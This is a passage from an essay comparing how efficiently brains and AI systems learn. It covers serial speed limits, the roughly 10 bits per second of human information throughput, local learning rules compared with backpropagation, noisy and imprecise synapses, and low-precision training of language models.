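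Some of that waiting is for memory. An Nvidia B200 has about 190 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8 terabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes about 24 milliseconds. A network that filled the memory and used every weight at every step would run at less than half the speed of the brain. Using each fetched weight for many tokens lets the chip process more examples per second but does not speed up the sequence of steps for any one example.

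A large network also has to run on many chips. A message between neighbouring chips takes microseconds, and combining results from thousands of chips takes longer. These delays are tiny compared with a sixth of a second, but they become important when a developer splits each step among many more chips.

Developers can also keep more chips busy by using larger batches, but the benefit eventually runs out. Each update contains random error because it is based on a sample of the training data, and quadrupling the batch size only halves that error. Once the error is small, a larger batch gives almost the same update, so the network needs nearly as many updates and the extra operations are mostly wasted.

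Learning through many small updates in sequence takes fewer operations than learning through a few large ones, because each update builds on the improvements before it and so makes better use of each example. Developers who want to finish training sooner use large batches and accept some wasted computation. A brain receives one stream of experience and can learn from each moment before the next arrives, so in this respect it learns efficiently.

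### Ten bits per second

How long learning takes also depends on how fast the learner can take in lessons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, an expert typist copies about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. This rate doesn't include variation in how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text.

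People memorise things at a similarly slow rate, so slow fingers are not the main reason. A record-holder for solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so remembering one takes 65 bits, which gives a rate of about 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out to 18 bits a second, and the record for a long string of ones and zeros to 5 bits a second.

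Some activities are faster. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. The figure for speech falls when the calculation accounts for context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the conversation so far, and found an average of 13 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour conveys only about 10. They regard this gap of about 8 orders of magnitude as unexplained. Slow neurons are a poor explanation, because a single cortical neuron can also transmit about 10 bits a second. Much of the gap seems to arise because the senses handle many signals at once, while people can follow only one conversation or consider one chess move at a time.

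In a published reply, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that the limit leaves out most of what the nervous system does. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), their objection is that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei did call the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies to perform a fixed task.

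The two sides have similar implications for learning from books. A textbook of 200,000 words contains about a million characters, or a million bits. A person would need 28 hours to take it in at 10 bits a second, or 6 to 10 hours at the rates for reading. DeepSeek-V3's training text contains very roughly 6e13 bits, at 4 bits per token, and would take a person about 190,000 years at 10 bits a second. The machine takes in text much faster, which saves time but does not make it learn more from each example.

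The disagreement matters more for skills people learn without deliberate study, such as catching a ball, and for the estimated shortage of data behind Davidson and Houlden's largest factor. At 10 bits a second, thirty years supply 1e10 bits, or one for every 10,000 synapses, which fits their claim that the brain has too little data for its size. If people could learn unconsciously from everything their senses gather, the total would be about 1e18 bits, or 10,000 per synapse, and the shortage would disappear. The true amount must be far lower, because most of what a person sees barely changes from one moment to the next.

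Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to match. The edges the kittens saw had orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and Zheng and Meister calculate that learning this takes only about 2 bits. But the calculation covers one simple fact about the surroundings. Learning to recognise thousands of objects, or to handle tools, takes much more information, and nobody has measured how much of it is learned without deliberate attention.

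### Networks with costly long connections

Limits on wiring may also help the brain by giving its networks a useful structure. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such limits on an artificial network. According to the University of Cambridge, they gave each unit a position in a virtual space and made connections harder to build the further apart two units were. The network then learned a simplified maze task that required holding the goal in memory and combining several pieces of information to choose the shortest route.

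The network developed several features of real brains that the researchers had not built in. It formed groups of closely connected units, with a few highly connected hubs that passed information between them. Single units also came to represent a mixture of things, such as several locations in the maze. Akarca said that the network needed much less wiring than a typical AI system, and *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) notes that such networks still performed strongly on their tasks.

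Other experiments support the link between distance and structure. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks learned the positions of their own neurons, and those with an extra penalty for distance became more modular as the pressure to keep connections weak increased. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that the brain's geometry gave simulated networks a learning advantage, and that only networks with a spatial layout predicted the activity in brain scans.

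These networks are small and their tasks are simple, so we can't tell from them whether penalizing long connections would help a large language model. They do suggest that local wiring has some benefits. A brain gets this structure as a by-product of saving space and energy, but a developer who removed every distance penalty might have to encourage a similar structure some other way. Local wiring also restricts which learning rules a brain can use, and this restriction may matter more than the signal delay.

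### What faster signals would save

Faster signals alone would save no operations for a learner that keeps the same algorithm. An algorithm with longer sequences of steps might save some, but nobody has measured the saving for any skill that people learn. Davidson and Houlden count slow signals among the reasons for their factor of 3 to 100, but the evidence on sequential steps gives little support for the upper end.

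There is no measured saving in training examples either. Small, frequent updates get more out of each example, but the brain can already make them.

AI could learn in much less time than the brain. If the brain takes 100 steps a second and each neuron fires about once a second, only about 1% of neurons fire in each step. A set of B200 processors that fetched only those neurons' weights would take about 0.24 milliseconds per step and could complete the brain's 1e11 steps in nine months, a saving of about 1.6 OOMs. If developers spread the network over enough chips to reach 10 microseconds per step, training would take 12 days, a saving of 3 OOMs. These figures assume that training data arrives just as fast, which is realistic for text and simulations but not for laboratory experiments or work with other people.

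Speed would not save energy by itself, and in a brain, faster axons would use more of it.

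## Local learning rules and the lack of shared weights

A synapse can change only in response to signals that reach it, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects. Researchers call a rule that uses only these signals a local learning rule. AI developers do not have this restriction. They train almost all large networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much every weight contributed to the network's error, however far the weight is from the output. They also use the same weights in many places at once, whereas separate synapses cannot share a weight. Both differences are among Forethought's reasons for estimating that freedom from physical constraints could make AI learning 3 to 100 times more efficient.

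### How backpropagation corrects a network

A small example network has one input neuron, two hidden neurons in the middle and one output neuron. The hidden and output neurons only add up their weighted inputs. The input is 1 and its weights to the hidden neurons are 0.5 and 0.2, so the hidden neurons' activities are also 0.5 and 0.2. The weights from the hidden neurons to the output are 2 and −1, so the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.2.

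The weights into the output neuron are easy to correct. Each changes in proportion to the error times the activity of the hidden neuron that feeds it, and a synapse there could have access to both. To correct the earlier weights, backpropagation multiplies the error by the weight connecting each hidden neuron to the output. This gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the first hidden neuron and 0.2 × −1 = −0.2 for the second, so the first should become more active and the second less. If every weight moves by a tenth of its correction, the weights into the hidden neurons become 0.54 and 0.18, and the output rises to about 0.91.

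In a deeper network, the computer repeats the multiplication layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A single backward pass produces a correction for every weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

A brain seems unable to do this exactly. Calculating the correction of 0.4 for the synapse onto the hidden neuron requires the number 2, which is the strength of a different synapse at the far end of that neuron's axon. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Chemicals do carry information back along axons, but *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) notes that this is orders of magnitude slower than the forward signals. A separate set of neurons could carry the errors backwards, but its synapses would need the same strengths as the forward ones and would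 have to stay matched to them as both sets learned. Brains have many connections that run in both directions, but neuroscientists do not believe they match this precisely.

Another difficulty is that backpropagation needs separate forward and backward phases, and the computer has to store every neuron's activity in between. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out that brain circuits run continuously, without clearly separate phases. Backpropagation's errors must also travel backwards without disturbing the neurons' ordinary activity, and known feedback connections in the brain don't work that way.

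The simplest local substitute is to send every neuron the same signal for success or failure. Each synapse can then adjust its strength based on that signal and its own recent activity. This works in small networks, but learning slows sharply in larger ones because each neuron's effect on the outcome is hard to distinguish from the effects of all the others.

### One filter for the whole image

Networks that recognise images usually share weights. A convolutional network detects a feature, such as an edge, by applying a filter, which is a small grid of weights, all over the image. A filter that covers 9 by 9 pixels in three colours has 243 weights. If it moves four pixels at a time across an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the network uses the same 243 weights in 3,136 positions, so an edge at any position helps to train the filter for all of them.

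In the brain, each patch of the visual field has its own neurons and synapses, and no known mechanism copies strengths from one synapse to another. Detecting the same feature everywhere would take about 760,000 synapses instead of 243 shared weights, and each patch would have to learn the feature from whatever appeared there.

Weight sharing saves memory and training examples, but it does not reduce the operations for each image, since the network still does the same number of multiplications. In principle, the filter above gets 3,136 times as many training examples from each image as a separate set of synapses would. The real saving is probably much smaller, because edges appear all over most scenes, so the synapses for every patch can learn about them at the same time, and eye movements bring the same object to many patches in turn. Sharing should matter more for rare objects that a person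 sees only once or twice.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, used backpropagation to train networks with and without shared weights on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network with shared weights misclassified 63.93% of new images, and the one without them misclassified 71.43%. The gap was small on CIFAR-10. They did not test how many more photographs the network without shared weights would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

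Transformer language models also share weights, applying the same ones to every token in a passage. A listener's brain gets much of this benefit without copying weights, since the same synapses can process each word as it arrives. The lack of weight sharing is therefore probably a bigger handicap for vision than for speech.

### Local alternatives on images

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback connections do not have to match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, fixed random numbers replace the 2 and −1 that backpropagation used in the example above. At first the corrections to the hidden neurons are no better than random. But the random feedback affects the weights into the hidden neurons, which affect the weights out of them. Over time the forward weights come to resemble the feedback weights, so the feedback pushes the hidden neurons in roughly the right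 direction.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an average error of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error was 2.4% even when the researchers randomly removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections. In another test, a network of noisy spiking neurons got 1.8% of digits wrong with forward and feedback signals running at the same time. Feedback alignment may therefore need neither matching weights nor separate forward and feedback phases.

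Feedback alignment did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. When Bartunov and colleagues trained networks without shared weights, feedback alignment misclassified 93.08% of images and backpropagation 71.43%. Target propagation, which sends each layer a desired pattern of activity instead of an error, was wrong at least 98% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The researchers warned that these methods might do better with more careful tuning, since others had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation. Depth is part of the problem. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that fixed random feedback works well in shallow networks but gets worse as layers are added.

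Predictive coding comes much closer to backpropagation. In these networks, every neuron has an error, which is the difference between its activity and the value that the previous layer predicts for it. During training, a researcher supplies the right answer at the output. The neurons then adjust their activity to minimize the total error, which spreads the error at the output back through the layers. Once the network has settled, each synapse changes according to the activity on one side and the error on the other, both available locally.

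Equilibrium propagation is a related method that only nudges the output towards or away from the right answer. It calculates the weight changes from the states the network settles into, and these changes approach backpropagation's as the nudge gets smaller.

Until recently, neither method worked well on large problems. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that standard predictive coding matched backpropagation in shallow networks but did worse in deeper ones, though several modifications closed most of the gap. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks.

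The largest result so far is in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026). Its ten-layer network misclassified 33.81% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 32.35% for the same network trained with backpropagation. The correct category was missing from the network's top five choices for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.20% with backpropagation.

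This network was not fully brain-like, because it was convolutional, and so shared its weights, and because it relied on matching forward and backward connections. Such a match may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because the two connections between a pair of neurons receive the same changes. If synapses also decay slowly, any initial difference between them fades.

Settling takes extra computation. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of rounds was usually equal to the number of layers. If a ten-layer network needs ten rounds for each nudge, I estimate that training takes roughly 7 to 14 times as many operations as backpropagation, depending on whether it uses one nudge or two.

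 On hardware that settles by itself, as a brain might, this would cost less time than it does on a computer.

Whether equilibrium propagation counts as local learning depends on the definition. Each synapse uses only local signals, but *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of learning rules, classes the method as an approximation to backpropagation. The review found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a large language model. For the brain, the classification matters less than the fact that local signals can carry nearly the same corrections as backpropagation.

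### Local alternatives on language

Language models show more clearly how much local learning rules reduce performance, because researchers have trained them at several sizes. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 28 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely ones.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared backpropagation with two methods that send no errors between layers. In the first, each layer has its own output and learns to predict the next token by itself. The second, the forward-forward algorithm that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. In networks with 124 million weights, backpropagation reached a perplexity of 28, layer-by-layer prediction 42, and forward-forward 258.

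Moon, Zaheer and colleagues tested a milder restriction in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They divided a model with about 400 million weights into four blocks of layers and used backpropagation within each block but not between blocks. The best version had a perplexity of about 11.9, compared with 11.2 for ordinary training.

Both teams also trained smaller models with backpropagation, which makes it possible to estimate how much text and computation backpropagation needs to match each local method's perplexity.

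| Local method | Text needed, relative to backpropagation | Operations needed, relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate blocks, 400 million weights | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Every layer separate, 124 million weights | 3 times | 9 times |
| Forward-forward, 124 million weights | More than 17 times | More than 300 times |

These figures are rough, and the 9 leaves out the operations needed to calculate a separate prediction at every layer. The extra computation also depends on the size of the model. When every layer learned separately, the same calculation gives about 1.6 times the operations for a model with 16 million weights and 9 times for the one with 124 million. But the larger model also had 12 layers instead of 4, so it had more separate parts. Moon and colleagues found that the gap shrank slightly as the model grew when the number of blocks was fixed at four.

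The results also suggest why separate training does worse. The first block predicted the next token almost as well as the whole model, and the later blocks added little. Each block learned whatever helped its own immediate prediction and was not trained to produce information that later blocks could use. Backpropagation does train early layers to do this, because it adjusts them to reduce the error at the final output.

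*The Price of Locality* isolated this effect in a 12-layer image network. With the forward-forward objective and no errors passing between layers, the network classified 53% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy rose to 76% when errors could pass within each of two six-layer blocks, and to 79% when they could pass through the whole network. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%. Most of forward-forward's disadvantage in this test therefore came from locality, and the rest came from its unusual objective.

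### Prospective configuration

All these comparisons use backpropagation as the standard for local rules. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain uses a different method, which they call prospective configuration, and that this method learns better in the situations animals face.

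Their example is a bear that has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led from the sight of the river to the expected sound. Some of those connections also help predict the smell, so the bear will expect the smell less strongly next time, even though it was right to expect it.

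In prospective configuration, the neurons settle into a pattern of activity that fits what the bear experienced before the synapses change. The hidden neurons become less active, which makes the prediction of salmon too weak. This produces a new error, and the synapses for smell strengthen to compensate. The bear corrects one expectation and keeps the other in a single update. With backpropagation, it would need several more visits to the river to restore the expectation that was wrongly weakened.

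The difference arises because backpropagation calculates the correction for each weight as if all the other weights would stay the same. When they all change together, the corrections can interfere with one another, especially in deep networks. Predictive coding networks avoid much of this interference if their outputs are set to the right answer, rather than nudged slightly toward it, and the networks have time to settle.

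Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation in simulations. Prospective configuration learned faster when the network updated its weights after every example, and did better with few examples. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing images, adapted faster when the meanings of some outputs changed, and earned more reward in three simple control tasks. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a poorly chosen rate for backpropagation does not explain the results.

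There are also signs that people learn by prospective configuration. In one experiment, participants moved a stick while a force pushed it in one direction on a blue background and in the other direction on a red one. They then felt the "blue" push on a red background, and this changed how they moved on the next blue trial. A small network with prospective configuration later reproduced this result, because the push reactivated the neuron that represented the blue context. With backpropagation, that neuron stayed inactive, so its connections did not change.

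These results make it plausible that a local rule could need fewer examples than backpropagation, but they come from small networks and fairly simple tasks. Much of the advantage appears when the network learns from one example at a time, whereas AI developers average corrections over large batches, which already removes much of the interference between examples. Kerjan and colleagues' tests on harder problems suggest the opposite. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, moving the outputs directly towards the answer, which is closer to the usual form of predictive coding, did clearly worse than the gentle nudges that approximate backpropagation. Nobody has shown that prospective configuration reduces the number of examples a large language model needs.

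### Hinton's case for backpropagation

Hinton helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and spent much of his career looking for a version the brain might use. In 2023 he said he had come to think backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. His main reason was that large language models store far more knowledge than any one person does, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections.

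This is good evidence that backpropagation packs more knowledge into each weight. It is weaker evidence that backpropagation learns more from each example, because the models also read far more than any person could. The two kinds of efficiency may conflict. A brain has a huge number of synapses and a short life, so it would benefit most from a rule that learns a lot from each experience, even if it uses synapses wastefully. A language model has fewer weights and plenty of text, so its developers care more about how much each weight can store than about how much the model learns from each example.

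### Children learn from far fewer words

A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 100,000 times as much language. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model also learned programming, advanced science and many languages. But even the 124-million-weight model in *The Price of Locality* was trained on about 20 times as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard, and models of that size fall far short of a child's understanding.

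Children also learn from what they see, touch and do, which gives words a meaning that a model has to infer from text. This probably explains part of the gap, but not simply because children get more data. Vision provides most of the information that reaches the brain, yet children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently.

The brain's learning rule is local, or close to it, yet children learn language from far fewer words than models trained with backpropagation do. Locality therefore cannot be the main reason a learner needs many examples, unless something else in the brain more than makes up for it. Inborn structure is the most obvious candidate. If evolution gave children a strong head start with language, they could need few words even if their learning rule were quite inefficient.

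Forethought estimates that the genome holds no more than about 1e9 bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses, so evolution could not have built in a detailed set of weights. But a short instruction can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Weight sharing takes only a few lines of code, and a network that uses it doesn't have to learn to detect the same edge separately in 3,136 places. The size of the genome therefore doesn't rule out a large innate head start, so the comparison with children can't establish exactly how much efficiency the brain loses to locality.

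### Hardware or algorithm?

The brain's hardware prevents synapses from accessing or copying each other's strengths, while its algorithm determines how it learns from the signals they do receive. The ImageNet result suggests that hardware with only local signals can still come close to backpropagation. If the brain does something similar, locality requires extra operations for settling but few extra examples. If the brain uses a much weaker rule, most of the loss comes from the algorithm, since the same hardware could have supported a better one.

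Forethought's total has separate factors for physical constraints and for fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm. Replacing the brain's learning rule with backpropagation could fit under either, but it should count only once. If it counts as removing a physical constraint, the language results support a factor of around 10, well inside the range of 3 to 100. If it counts as a better algorithm, the physical factor depends only on slow signals and the lack of shared weights. No one has measured how many operations removing either limit would save, so the physical factor could be below 3.

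AI systems already avoid these limits by using backpropagation and shared weights, but Forethought still assumes that they learn 10,000 times less efficiently than the brain. Developers would gain extra efficiency from these advantages only by combining them with whatever makes brains efficient.

### What escaping local learning would save

Replacing local learning with backpropagation might save up to about 1 OOM of operations. Estimates based on two local methods, training each layer separately and letting a network settle, both give roughly this figure. The figure is uncertain because it comes from networks far smaller than a brain, and nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses. If the brain's rule were as weak as forward-forward, the saving would exceed 2.5 OOMs, but such a weak rule is unlikely given how fast children learn.

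Learning without the restriction to local rules would probably save between zero and 0.5 orders of magnitude in examples, based on the factor of 3 for language models whose layers learn separately. The saving could be negative if prospective configuration keeps its advantage in larger networks. Shared weights would save further examples, mainly in vision, but no experiment has measured how many.

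Backpropagation would not make learning faster for a given number of operations, and may make it slower. Layers that learn locally can update without waiting for errors to come back from the output, which is one reason engineers study local rules for training models across loosely connected computers. Any reduction in energy use would come from needing fewer operations, and would be partly offset by the energy used to move more data.

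## Noisy and imprecise synapses

When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse often releases no neurotransmitter, which wastes the energy the neuron used to send the spike. When it does release some, the size of the response varies from one spike to the next, whereas a computer chip gets the same answer every time it multiplies the same two numbers.

Noise in transmission is different from imprecision in what a synapse stores. A synapse could pass on single spikes unreliably and still hold a precise average strength. Similarly, a weighted coin could have exactly a 62% chance of landing heads, even though one toss reveals almost nothing about that number.

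### Where the noise comes from

The channels that carry charge into a neuron open and close at random, and a change in voltage or the arrival of a chemical only changes the probability that they open or close. The randomness averages out over a large area of membrane, but a synapse is too small for that. Its receiving side has only 2 to 20 channels of a type important for learning, and only a few of them conduct at any time (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015, *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*).

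A larger source of noise is the release of the chemical, which a synapse stores in small packets. A spike makes a packet more likely to open but doesn't guarantee it. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) cites recordings in which 30 to 40% of spikes released nothing, even at connections with up to ten release sites. If the ten sites act independently, each releases a packet on only about one spike in ten.

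The response to a packet also varies with how close the packet opens to the receptors on the other side and how recently the synapse was active. During a burst of spikes, synapses that rarely release packets become more likely to do so, while those that release them easily soon run low.

### The price of averaging

Averaging reduces noise, but the energy required grows with the square of the precision. The average of *N* independent signals has an error √*N* times smaller than that of a single signal, and sending them takes *N* times the energy. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the energy.

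For example, suppose a synapse releases its chemical for half of all spikes, and the receiving neuron estimates the spike rate from the number of releases. After *n* spikes, the relative error from failed releases is 1/√*n*. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 spikes, or less than two minutes at one spike a second. Reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 spikes, or nearly three hours.

A neuron can also average across its synapses. If 1,000 synapses of equal strength receive a spike at the same moment and each fails half the time, the failures change the total input by only about 3%. The synapses can carry different signals, so this averaging takes no extra energy. It is less effective when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, because a 3% error in either one can be larger than the difference between them.

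Averaging also has a limit when neurons share their errors. Barta and Kostal (2024), in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, simulated 1,000 neurons that took input from the same outside group, which made their random variations rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two neurons is *r*, the variance of the average of *N* neurons is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N* times that of one neuron. With a correlation of only 0.01, averaging 100 neurons reduces the error to 14% of a single neuron's, and adding more neurons cannot reduce it below 10%. In the simulations, feedback from inhibitory neurons weakened the correlations but raised the network's energy use. When the neurons shared a lot of input, the network still carried more information per unit of energy with the feedback than without it.

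Some of the brain's noise is therefore probably a way to save energy, which fits the finding that hungry mice use less energy in the visual cortex and see less precisely.

### How many strengths can a synapse have?

A synapse's size is a good guide to its stored strength, which nobody can read directly. In the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, most excitatory synapses sit on tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite, and stronger synapses have larger bulbs. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have had the same spikes on both sides, so a perfectly precise learning process should make them the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

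Bartol and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about 6 micrometres across. In this block and in tissue from two other rats, they found 17 pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3% of the average volume, compared with 39% when one axon's two synapses were on different dendrites.

Across all the synapses, the largest bulb had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers calculated how many sizes would fit in that range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With 8.3% variation, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so 26 sizes fit. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

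Synapses fail so often that they probably achieve this precision by averaging over time. To reach 8.3% variation, a synapse that releases neurotransmitter on half of its spikes has to average over about 145 spikes, and one that releases on a tenth of them needs about 1,300. At one spike a second, this takes between 2 and 22 minutes, and other sources of noise would make it take longer. A protein that helps to change synapses adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours, so it could do the averaging.

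Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the same bulbs into bins and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. This result supports the original figure less than it seems to, because the study reused the main block of tissue and only 10 of the pairs, and the standard error is more than 5 sizes. The study also showed that the earlier method is sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large bulb from another data set would raise the earlier count from 26 sizes to 39, but would raise the new count only from 24 to 25.

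Synapses in another part of the hippocampus seem to be less precise. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) reports only 10 sizes there, or about 3 bits, even after stimulation that strengthened the synapses.

The strongest challenge comes from *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022), which mapped 1,960 synapses between neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. In 160 cases, one neuron connected to another through exactly two synapses, often on different branches. Synapse sizes fell into two overlapping groups, small and large. Both synapses of a pair belonged to the same group about 82% of the time, but within a group their exact sizes were unrelated. The neurons' shared activity seems to have determined only whether a synapse was small or large,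 which is at most one bit of information.

The researchers suspect that much of the remaining variation is random drift, since synapses keep changing size even when drugs block the neurons' activity. But local activity differs between distant branches of a neuron, so some of the variation could be learned. The two groups also disappeared when the analysis included synapses from other types of neuron. A synapse in the cortex might therefore store anywhere from about 1 to 5 bits.

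Limiting synapses to a few possible strengths may not reduce memory much. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that when a neuron has a realistic number of synapses, synapses limited to a few strengths can store about as much as synapses whose strength can vary continuously.

### When unreliable synapses help

Schug and colleagues tested how failed releases affect a whole network by training it to recognise handwritten digits. Training changed both the strength of each synapse and its probability of release. Synapses that kept receiving large corrections became more reliable, and the rest became less reliable. The researchers estimated energy use from the synapses' average strength, because currents on the receiving side use most of the energy in transmission.

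For the same energy, this network extracted more information about the digits than one with perfectly reliable synapses. It concentrated its energy on a small number of important synapses, and removing the least reliable synapses did much less harm than removing synapses at random. But when every synapse had the same fixed probability of release, the network needed more energy than the reliable one. The saving came from being selective about which synapses to make reliable. A machine could be selective without noise, for example by deleting unimportant weights.

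The same arrangement helped the network keep old skills. It learned five pairs of digits one after another, and the more reliable a synapse had become, the less later training could change it. This preserved earlier digits better than ordinary training did. The researchers then kept the protection but fixed every release probability at one half. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on the digit pairs and by 5.6 points in a test where each task scrambled the pixels differently. They think learned unreliability helps because different tasks then rely on different synapses. In a simpler test with a single artificial neuron, the benefit shrank as the neuron's memory filled up.

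Noise might also carry information. Laurence Aitchison and colleagues proposed in *Synaptic plasticity as Bayesian inference* (2021) that a synapse keeps track of how uncertain its strength is. An uncertain synapse would change more in response to new evidence, and its responses would vary more, so the receiving neuron's activity would reflect the uncertainty. In 2024 James Malkin and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for some of the same evidence. They trained artificial networks in which more reliable synapses used more energy. The less variable synapses ended up with lower learning rates, as Aitchison's theory predicts, although the networks weren't designed to track uncertainty. Finding this pattern in a brain would therefore not show that synapses represent uncertainty.

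AI developers sometimes add noise on purpose. One method, dropout, switches off a random selection of a network's units for each training example. This makes it harder for the network to memorise accidental details of its examples, because no particular combination of units is always available. Dropout is most useful when a network has many weights and few training examples. Developers often leave it out when they train large language models, which process most of their training text only once.

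If a brain has far more synapses than data points, as the Chinchilla comparison suggests, it should be especially prone to memorising coincidences in its data. Noise could reduce this and so help the brain learn more from each example, although nobody has shown that failed neurotransmitter releases do this in a living brain. A machine has an advantage because developers can use dropout during training and then switch it off.

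### What precision is worth in AI training

Developers can measure the value of precise weights by training the same artificial network with different numbers of bits per weight. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, fewer than the 26 synapse sizes in the hippocampus. Chips process numbers faster and with less energy when the numbers have fewer bits.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits in their main experiments, and tested their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They found that lower precision has much the same effect as a smaller network. If a model has *N* weights of *P* bits each, it performs like a precise model with

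*N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))

weights, where γ is a constant fitted to the results. The first few bits matter most, and each further bit adds less. Rounding the network's activities as well as its weights multiplies the loss. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses a curve in which the benefit of extra bits levels off.

Kumar and colleagues calculated that training at 7 to 8 bits gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute, assuming that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits. A network trained below 4 bits would have to be more than four times as large to compensate.

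A better training method soon made low precision more attractive. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 30 to 800 million weights, rounding both weights and activities. They spread out unusually large values before rounding and ignored corrections that rounding had made unreliable. The last column of the table gives the number of 16-bit weights equivalent to one rounded weight.

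| Bits per number | Possible values | Worth in 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.00 |

A 4-bit weight is worth 70% of a 16-bit one but takes a quarter of the storage, so 4 bits gave the best performance for a given model size in bits. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier optimum of 7 to 8 bits, because Panferov and colleagues assumed plentiful training and minimised the resources needed to run the finished model.

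Larger models seem to lose even less. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia describes training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using 4-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also notes that models have been trained at low precision on trillions of tokens without losing accuracy, though this includes formats other than 4-bit.

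These experiments differ from a brain because the computer rounds the weights when it uses them but also keeps a more precise copy, which it updates during training. If each correction is a hundredth of the gap between two 4-bit values, the precise copy adds them up, and a hundred corrections together move the rounded weight one step. Without that copy, ordinary rounding would erase every correction and the weight would never change. A synapse might solve this problem with slower chemical changes that add up, or by making a full step at random one time in a hundred. If it can't, low precision would harm a brain more than it harms these models.

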